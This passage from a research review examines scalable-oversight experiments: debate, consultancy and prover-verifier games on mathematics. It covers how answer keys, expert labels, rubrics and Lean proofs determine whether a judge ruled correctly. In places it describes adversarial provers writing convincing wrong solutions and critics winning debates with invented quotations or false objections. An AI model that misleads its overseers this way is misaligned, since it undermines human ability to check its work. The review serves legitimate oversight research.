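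In a further test, the researchers left the solutions unchanged but gave the models false reference answers. When the false reference matched a solution's own wrong answer, the share of these flawed solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had located the first error exactly without a reference, it passed the solution after seeing the matching false answer.

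A false reference that contradicted a sound solution had the opposite effect. The models flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often, usually claiming to have found a mistake in an intermediate step.

This suggests another danger when a judge re-solves a problem. If its answer contains the same mistake as the strong model's, the agreement may stop it from noticing a flaw it would otherwise have caught. The effect may be weaker than in the physics study, because a judge should be less sure of its own answer than of a reference that the prompt described as known to be correct.

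### What "sound" means in prover-verifier games

Research on prover-verifier games builds the final-answer label into its definitions. In these games, a strong model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a weaker model (the verifier) can check, while an adversarial version of the prover learns to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, define the two properties that the verifier should have:

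- *Completeness*: the verifier accepts every solution from the prover that has a right final answer.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every solution that has a wrong final answer.

Neither definition involves the prover's argument. If the prover used the false rule to find the minimum of x + 1/x, completeness would require the verifier to accept its solution. A verifier that solved every problem itself and never read the reasoning would satisfy both definitions. So a proof that a game leads to soundness and completeness in this sense doesn't show that the prover's arguments are valid.

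Training a prover to be checkable can also make it less accurate, a loss researchers call a legibility tax. According to Kim and Lee, Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that a prover trained this way solved about 60% of grade-school problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by first training a solver for accuracy and then training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions. The solver was right on 57.0% of the test problems and the translator on 56.9%, while a prover trained by a version of the older method was right on 22.3%.

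They call the translator faithful because its final answer matches the solver's 99.8% of the time, but it could reach the same answer by a different argument. They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, so their results show that the translations preserved accuracy, but not that they improved the arguments.

### Why extra rounds add so little

Debate is meant to narrow a long argument to one disputed step, but GSM8K problems are too short to need much narrowing. The two-option format simplifies the dispute further. Once a debater points out that 33 comes from taking a quarter of one pack of pencils, neither side has much left to add.

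Several studies have found that further rounds make little or no difference. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared debates of two and four turns on GSM8K and found no significant effect, which they say agrees with earlier experiments. Elasky and colleagues examined the three pairs of models for which debate helped on the programming problems and puzzles. Judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the speeches after the critic's first message. Their June results on competition mathematics also show no consistent benefit from those later speeches.

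More argument from the same side didn't help either. When Elasky and colleagues added a second independent consultant on the programming problems, the judge's score rose by 2 points in the stronger Qwen pair, which was not significant, and fell by nearly 6 in the weaker pair.

One explanation is that extra rounds are useless because the critic makes its best objection in its first message and then repeats it. If so, experimenters should ask for only one critique, on hard problems as well as easy ones.

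The other possible explanation is that the GSM8K problems used by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues were too simple for extra rounds to help. They point out that in the original theory of debate, extra rounds help only with problems higher up the "polynomial hierarchy", a ladder of increasingly complex kinds of problem. On the lowest rung, one piece of evidence settles a claim. For example, anyone can confirm a proposed factor of a large number by dividing. On the next rung, a claim has the form "there is a move that works against every reply", so the judge needs to see the best reply. Each further rung adds another exchange.

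A long solution isn't necessarily high on this ladder. If a forty-step solution contains one arithmetic slip, a critic can point to it in a single message. The same is true of a long program that fails on one particular input, which may be why extra rounds added nothing on programming problems either. Extra rounds should matter when the objection itself is open to dispute.

A small dispute of this kind arises over minimising x + 1/x. The critic says the rule about equal terms is false. The solver replies that it holds when the product is fixed, as it is here. The critic answers that the original solution never mentioned this condition. The exchange helps the judge decide whether the argument was false or merely incomplete, but the final answer is 2 either way. Scoring only the final answer can therefore make later rounds look useless even when they improve the judge's understanding of the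 argument.

The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. The judge that Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened gained from a rebuttal, so extra rounds aren't useless to every judge. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to prompted models, since rounds that don't change a verdict might still be useful in training. A better test would sort problems by how many replies it takes to settle the main objection, then compare one critique with several rounds at each level. The gain from extra rounds should grow with the number of replies needed if the problems have been too simple, and should be zero at every level if extra rounds are useless.

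### From checkable problems to harder ones

Despite these problems, there is a good case for tasks with checkable answers, because their labels are more objective than judgements of arguments. In the physics study, the experts and the panel of models agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of solutions, but they agreed on whether the solution contained an error for only 79.3%.

Final answers are also cheap to check. Petrov and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5.4 verify every argument in their benchmark would cost about $4,800, or more than $12,000 with their additional experiments. They considered proof-only problems, but the cheaper models they tried as markers were too inaccurate or favoured certain models. A cheaper marker has less to judge when the final answer is known, so even researchers who care mainly about proofs have a reason to choose problems that have one.

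However, unreliable labels for arguments aren't necessarily worse than reliable labels for answers. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With 10% of labels wrong, a 10-point gain appears as 8 points, which a larger sample can still detect. Final-answer labels count a judge as wrong for accepting a critic's correct objections to a right answer, and a larger sample doesn't remove this systematic error.

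Supporters of these tasks can also argue that a protocol that fails on easy, checkable problems is unlikely to succeed on harder ones. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of failure.

Finding that debate has no benefit on easy problems is only weak evidence that it doesn't work on hard ones. Suppose an experimenter thinks debate is equally likely to work or not work on hard problems. If it does work on them, the experimenter expects an 80% chance of seeing no benefit on GSM8K, because judges make few errors there and debaters have little to argue about. If it doesn't, the expected chance is 95%. After seeing no benefit on GSM8K, the experimenter should lower the probability that debate works on hard problems from 50% to only about 46%.

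Active harm is stronger evidence, especially when its cause should get worse with difficulty. Suppose a critic wins by making up quotations and the judge doesn't check them, and the experimenter expected this in 15% of cases if debate works on hard problems and 60% if it doesn't. The probability should then fall from 50% to 20%. A judge that can't detect an invented quotation in a short solution will hardly do better with a long one. (All these percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on the exact values.)

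Success on checkable problems doesn't guarantee success on problems that are harder to check either. With programs and grid puzzles, a judge can test a critic's objection on an example. Objections to a research plan may be much harder to test. If a critic says that an experiment has a hidden confounding factor, the judge may have no way to find out whether it does. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will help with such tasks by exposing hidden assumptions, but they call this a hypothesis. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that protocols may do well in their tests only because the tasks have known answers.

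The strong model may also be a worse critic on harder problems. Developers can train models directly on mathematics problems with answer keys, but skill at finding answers doesn't fully carry over to writing proofs. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, reports that GPT-5.4 got 75% of final answers right on the 40 questions that have them, and wrote complete solutions in an estimated 49% of cases. The two figures may not cover the same questions, and the paper still treats final answers as a useful guide to a model's ability.

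The contrast is sharper in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests proofs in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score 100% on the final answers of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. On the research problems, GPT-5.5 reached a proof coverage of 18.1% over five runs, and Opus 4.8 reached 4.5%. The research problems are much harder, so the switch from answers to proofs can explain only part of the drop. But an experimenter who chose a critic by its final answers on the examination could not tell the two models apart, and could easily pick the one that is weaker at proofs.

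## Using proofs as test material

An experimenter who distrusts final answers can ask for proofs instead, so that the judge has to rule on the whole argument. The experimenter then needs another way to know whether the judge ruled correctly. Experts can pass or fail each proof, score it against a rubric, or label every step. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

### Expert verdicts

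For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection for it, graded the proofs as correct or incorrect within four weeks. They couldn't spend hours on each problem, so the team gave them official solutions where these existed and let them abstain from grading proofs they found too convoluted. After the first few hundred proofs, the judges also saw possible flaws that OpenAI's o4-mini had listed.

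Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives an error rate of about 5%. Random errors at this rate would do little harm, shrinking a true gain of 10 points to 9, but most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked a mistake, the kind of error a good critic finds. Suppose experts pass 100 proofs, 8 of which contain a mistake they missed. If the judge in an oversight experiment catches 1 of the 8 alone and 6 after a debate, the 5 extra catches count as false alarms because those proofs are labelled correct. Two experts can also miss the same mistake, so the true error rate may be above 5%.

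Experimenters can reduce this problem by having an expert review any objection that conflicts with the label. They have to do this for every protocol, because rechecking only the debates would favour debate.

Saturation is also a problem with proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the expert label on 89.3% of 292 test proofs. If 5% of the labels are wrong, independently of GPT-5's own errors, its true accuracy is about 94%, close to the 95% estimated for the human judges. A newer model used as the judge may make too few errors for any benefit from debate to be measurable with labels of this quality. By contrast, GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, below the 64% a judge would get by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of the test proofs were correct.

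Contamination seems to matter less for proofs than for short answers, since showing models the official solution brought only small gains, none statistically significant.

### Marks from a rubric

Olympiad markers give each solution 0 to 7 points, using a rubric that assigns points to parts of the proof. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested how well models can grade this way. They took official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors meant to lose a chosen number of points. Two experts then graded each of the resulting 48 solutions.

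The experts gave exactly the same mark in 58% of cases and were within one point of each other in 85%. They scored 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and that counts a four-point disagreement 16 times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Models that had the rubric and a reference solution scored below 0.70, and the best model without them scored 0.53.

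In an oversight experiment, a model that labels proofs for the experimenter may use the rubric, but the judge may not, because the rubric and reference solution amount to an answer key. The 0.53 figure is therefore the better guide to what an unaided judge can do, although it is a rough estimate based on only 48 solutions to six problems.

A model can also grade too high or too low on average. With one standard prompt and the rubric, Gemini 3 Pro scored proofs too high by an average of 1.35 points and Kimi K2.5 by 2.24, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored them too low by 0.69. If a lenient model supplies the labels, a judge is penalized for rejecting bad proofs that the model scored too high.

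An experimenter who needs a yes-or-no label must also choose a pass mark, and a one-point disagreement near that mark changes the label. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the middle of the scale by allowing only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. For half of its 100 combinatorics problems, the model must also produce an explicit object, such as a colouring or a tiling, which a program checks. The benchmark lowers a high mark if the proof fails this check. Such proofs often had a hidden gap, such as claiming that an object exists without giving a usable description of it. Checking the grader this way takes little effort, but it works only for problems that have something to construct.

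Inserting errors into proofs simplifies labeling because the experimenter knows where the errors are. However, these deliberate mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, which is also a weakness of assigning a model the wrong answer.

### Labels on single steps

A judge can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, and a pass-or-fail label still counts the verdict as correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, argue that researchers running debate experiments need to know where the errors are. If judges become less accurate on harder problems, they may find the debates harder to follow, or debaters may be winning more often with false objections. In the second case, training on the judge's verdicts would teach models to mislead. Both explanations can produce the same accuracy, so telling them apart requires comparing the debaters' objections with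 the real flaws.

Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets of long solutions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or described its errors. The flawed solutions contain errors that lead to a wrong conclusion, so a judge that works out the right conclusion can reject them without finding the flaw. The datasets also can't be used to test whether a judge notices a bad argument for a right answer.

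For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 80 recent olympiad problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 and kept 200 of the solutions. Mathematicians, most with advanced degrees, labelled each of the 1,860 steps in these solutions, and every label went through three rounds of review.

The work took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. Measuring precisely how many of a judge's errors a debate corrects would require 1,600 labelled problems. At the same rate, labelling them would take 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person.

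The labels also depend on how steps that follow from a mistake are counted. Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake, even if the reasoning from that mistake is correct. A judge that finds the original mistake but accepts the deductions after it would therefore get several labels wrong. Comparing only the first error avoids this, but people may disagree about where it is. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, when experts and a panel of models both found an error, they chose the same step only about half the time.

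The results support labelling where errors occur. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B had almost the same balanced accuracy on whole solutions, about 84%. When asked for the first wrong step, the smaller model scored 46% and the larger one 64%. Part of this difference came from how the question was asked. When the researchers had the smaller model judge every step and took the first one it rejected as its answer, its score rose to 66%. An experimenter could easily conclude that a judge doesn't understand a proof when the real problem is the prompt.

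### Is checking a proof easier than writing one?

Debate depends on judges being able to check arguments that they couldn't have produced. Pandit and colleagues tested a related claim by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On nearly all problems, the share of steps that a model labelled correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

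In this comparison, a model can match its solving score without checking anything. Suppose it writes ten steps and six are correct. If it then approves all ten, it labels six correctly, so its solving and checking scores are both 60%. Catching one of the four errors without rejecting a correct step raises its checking score to 70%. The comparison therefore shows that the models usually did better than they would have by approving every step, but it doesn't show that checking is easier than solving.

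A verifier that approves every step gets a balanced accuracy of 50%. On single steps, GPT-5 scored 86.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.3%, barely better than chance. The weaker verifiers approved nearly every step, and models that were better at solving hard problems generally scored higher as verifiers. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some ability to solve. Both of their conclusions could be true, since a model might find checking somewhat easier than solving and still be unable to check proofs far beyond its level. Overseeing much stronger models would require that kind of checking.

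A judge with less room to reason is also worse at checking proofs. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on a similar balanced measure from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts did not meaningfully improve gpt-oss-20B's results.

Models may be especially bad at checking their own proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues compared four models as judges of each other's proofs, and three were least accurate on their own. OpenAI's o3, for example, correctly judged 77% of its own proofs and at least 85% of the proofs by each of the other three. An experiment in which one model writes, criticises and judges a proof may therefore make checking look harder than it would be for an equally capable judge that did not write the proof.

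Finding an error may also be much harder than confirming one someone else has pointed out. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, using gpt-oss-120B on research-level proofs. They measured how often the model rated a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing gives 50%. The model scored 68% when judging whole proofs and 90% when separating serious claimed errors from trivial or imaginary ones.

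This is encouraging for debate, in which a critic searches for errors and the judge only has to confirm them. The two tasks may not be equally hard, though, because some of the imaginary errors may have been easy to dismiss. These claims also came from a model trying to find errors, and a critic arguing to win could invent more convincing ones.

### When there are few experts to spare

Nie and colleagues start from a practical problem, which is that models can produce proofs of open problems much faster than experts can read them, and most of the proofs are wrong. They want a filter that rejects as many wrong proofs as possible while losing no more than a fixed share of the right ones. If *v* is the share of proofs that are valid, *r* the share of invalid proofs that the filter rejects, and *m* the share of valid proofs that it mistakenly rejects, then

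expert reviews per valid proof found = 1 + (1 − v)(1 − r) / (v(1 − m))

Their method has a model look for errors in the whole proof and in smaller and smaller parts of it. The model then judges 16 times whether each claimed error is real and serious. The filter rejects the proof if any single error gets enough votes. They compared this with asking the model 16 times whether the whole proof is valid.

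If 5% of proofs are valid and the filter may lose 5% of those, their results for gpt-oss-120B on research-level proofs imply the following workload:

| Filter | Invalid proofs rejected | Expert reviews per valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.0 |
| Votes on the whole proof | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| Votes on each claimed error | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| Same, with a model trained to confirm errors | 62.3% | 8.5 |

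Across the researchers' benchmarks, the untrained method sent experts 46% fewer invalid proofs than voting did, and the trained version sent 57% fewer. They chose each filter's threshold using the same proofs they tested it on, so these reductions are probably somewhat overstated.

A filter like this could make proof experiments cheaper, but its rejections are poor evidence that a proof is wrong. The filter uses a critique procedure much like the one being tested, so a debate that makes the same mistakes as the filter would look accurate. Experts would need to read a random sample of the rejected proofs as well as the accepted ones.

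*ProofCouncil* (2026) shows how unreliable a model's verdict on a research proof can be. A critic helped filter out wrong solutions on almost all problems, but it accepted one that relied on a technical claim not found in the cited references. It also repeatedly rejected a solution that human referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. On another problem, a critic that remembered the earlier discussion accepted seven incomplete versions of a solution, while a critic that started fresh rejected all seven.

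*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes three attempts by a group of models to solve one open problem. The system required all its verifiers to agree, and the problem remained unsolved. With a single verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times. Requiring agreement protects against false claims of success, but it also makes one mistaken verifier more likely to block a correct proof.

Some benchmark scores depend on similar model verdicts. *TCSAlgBench* reports proof coverage for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and counts a proof only if GPT-5.5 accepts it in at least two of three votes. GPT-5.5 is therefore grading its own proofs and a competitor's. The voters don't see the earlier verdicts from the proof search, so those verdicts can't bias them, but they could still miss the same errors as the prover.

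*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly sampled research conjectures and lets its model reviewer answer "inconclusive". This is more honest than forcing a verdict, but researchers running an oversight experiment must then decide what to do with the inconclusive proofs. Excluding them removes many of the hardest cases, and counting them as wrong penalises a judge that correctly accepts one.

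### Debate on whole proofs

No published experiment appears to have compared debate, consultancy and unaided judging by having a weaker judge rule on whole proofs that were independently labelled. The 2026 mathematics experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues used final answers. So did *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a study of how groups of models use each other's critiques on olympiad problems.

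In one test, Nie and colleagues used an existing debate method to check the proofs in Hard2Verify. Voting on the debate's verdicts rejected 78.8% of the invalid proofs while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. Confirming each error raised in the debate increased the share of invalid proofs rejected to 84.6%, under the same limit. Elasky and colleagues distinguish such methods, in which several models discuss a question and often settle it by majority vote, from debate as an oversight protocol, in which the debaters try to persuade a separate judge.

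*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) uses a grading prompt that is closer in form to a debate. Two critics attack a proof, a "Defender" answers each criticism, and the critics must explain why any criticism they keep still holds after the Defender's answer. But a single model plays all the parts, so the debaters are no more capable than the judge.

Ospanov and colleagues built a grading method similar to consultancy. A model writes a case for each mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair the cases are, rating the promising ones more often. Compared with a majority vote using the best prompt, agreement with the experts rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Arguing for every possible verdict can evidently help a grader, but the experiment doesn't show whether it helps a weaker judge, because the same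 model was both advocate and grader and had the rubric and reference solution in both roles.

A proper experiment could start with the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify. A weaker judge would rule on each solution without help, after reading a defence of it, and after reading a critique of it. The step labels would show whether the critic had attacked a step that was wrong. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error on 200 solutions would be about ±5.5 percentage points. That is small enough to detect gains as large as those on programming problems, but not the smaller gains on GSM8K.

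Such an experiment could also borrow a rule from *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026). Under this rule, a critic's claim counts only if it comes with a "witness", such as a counterexample, contradiction or precisely identified gap, that a verifier can check within a fixed budget. The rule would make bluffing harder and give experts a narrower question to answer when they disagree with the critic. It would also exclude sound objections that take too long to check, and such objections may be more common on hard proofs.

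### What a formal checker settles

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer checks. Freer and Subramanian's *Lean* (2026) explains that a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) adds that users can export a proof and check it with independent software. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents this kind of checking as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check every result they rely on.

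A proof that compiles isn't automatically acceptable, because its author might have changed the theorem or assumed something extra. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, use a tool called Comparator to prevent this. It works as follows:

1. Build the submitted proof in an isolated environment.
2. Confirm that the theorem matches a trusted statement.
3. Reject the proof if it uses any assumption not on an approved list.
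4. Check the proof with Lean's kernel.

Such proofs have become much easier to get in little more than a year. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues reported that the best formal model they compared solved less than 19% of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct natural-language proofs for about 83% of the PutnamBench problems they sampled. By October 2026, the system built by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had produced accepted Lean proofs for all 672 problems in the set. It also solved 251 of 304 problems on a benchmark of research-level formal mathematics.

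The kernel doesn't check whether the trusted statement matches the intended problem. For example, someone might translate the earlier problem of finding the smallest value of x + 1/x for positive x into Lean as "for every positive x, x + 1/x is at least 2". A proof of this passes every check, but the problem also requires showing that the sum reaches 2. If a statement contains conditions that no number can satisfy, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues translate physics problems into Lean, a model checks the translations for missing laws, statements that are trivially true and statements that assume the answer. That review depends on a judgement about meaning, which can be wrong.

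Lean is also limited in an oversight experiment because it labels the formal proof, not the argument that the judge reads. A solver could justify the minimum of x + 1/x for positive x with the false rule that a sum is smallest when its terms are equal, then attach a valid Lean proof that uses a different method. The theorem would be true but the written argument would still be bad, which is the same problem that final-answer labels have.

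Second, Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a written proof that fails to compile isn't necessarily flawed. The translation may contain a slip, or Lean's library may lack the necessary definitions. An experimenter can be sure a proof is bad by choosing a false claim and proving in Lean that it is false. For example, a model might argue that x + 4/x² is never less than 3.1 for positive x. Any argument for this must be flawed, because the sum is 3 at x = 2. But a judge that tries x = 2 can reject the claim without reading the argument, so re-solving is a problem here too. This approach works best with claims that the judge is unlikely to settle alone.

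### Two cases from 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion".

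OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A kernel catches false steps in a formal proof, but readers of a manuscript with no formal proof have to rely on the written argument. Reading all 722 would take about 1,800 hours at two and a half hours each, the time a Hard2Verify solution took, and research papers usually need much longer.

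Nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts carefully in a day, so the three withdrawals don't establish an error rate. Nie and colleagues ran their error-finding method on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem, and found mathematical mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. Whether such a paper counts as "correct" depends on whether the label applies to the theorem or to the proof as written, so an experimenter has to choose between them before any judge sees the paper.

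The second case is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues cite a recent AI system's resolution of it, which has been formalised in Lean.

A formal proof removes the need for a debate about its steps. People still have to judge whether the formal theorem matches what mathematicians mean by the problem, including what counts as a smooth solution, but that leaves much less to check. Many experts know exactly what the statement of a famous problem should be, whereas perhaps only a few people could tell that a definition in a new theorem from a specialised field was slightly wrong.

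### Does mathematics still need a judge?

The Navier–Stokes case suggests that once someone has stated and proved a theorem in Lean, formal checking makes judged argument unnecessary for establishing its truth. A developer who can get a formal proof has no reason to ask a weaker model which of two debaters is more convincing. But Nie and colleagues point out that formalising research proofs still takes substantial resources, though this may change as models get better at it.

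Others might object that being able to check proofs by machine makes mathematics a poorer model of the tasks for which people want oversight, since no proof checker can verify a research plan or a policy recommendation. Kenton and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the tasks most relevant to scalable oversight involve value judgements, unclear standards of correctness or outputs that are hard for people to evaluate, and that debate may behave differently on such tasks.

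Every experiment of this kind needs an answer key that the judge can't see, and a formal proof is a more reliable key than an expert with a 5% error rate, so having a checker isn't a problem in itself. The stronger objection is that developers can also use the checker to train the models. Training on millions of proofs, with the kernel's output as the reward, should make a model unusually good at finding errors in mathematics. Developers can't train a critic of research plans this way. An experiment with a critic trained on Lean could therefore show how well debate works with an excellent critic, but overestimate how well it would work where no such training is possible.

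Mathematical disputes are also unusually easy to settle. If two debaters disagree about a step, they can break it into smaller steps until it is clear which debater is wrong. Disputes about a research plan often can't be settled without new data.

Checking whether a formal statement means what its author intended is a better match for oversight experiments than checking proofs, because Lean cannot do it and people must. It also matters, since a subtle mistake in the statement can make an enormous proof worthless. An experimenter could take statements that experts have approved, weaken some of them slightly, and have a strong model argue to a weaker judge that each one is faithful to the original problem. The judge could not answer by solving the problem, because an altered statement can still be true. The experimenter would know which statements had been altered, but deliberate errors may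 differ from those that models make on their own, so the test should also include mistranslations by models.
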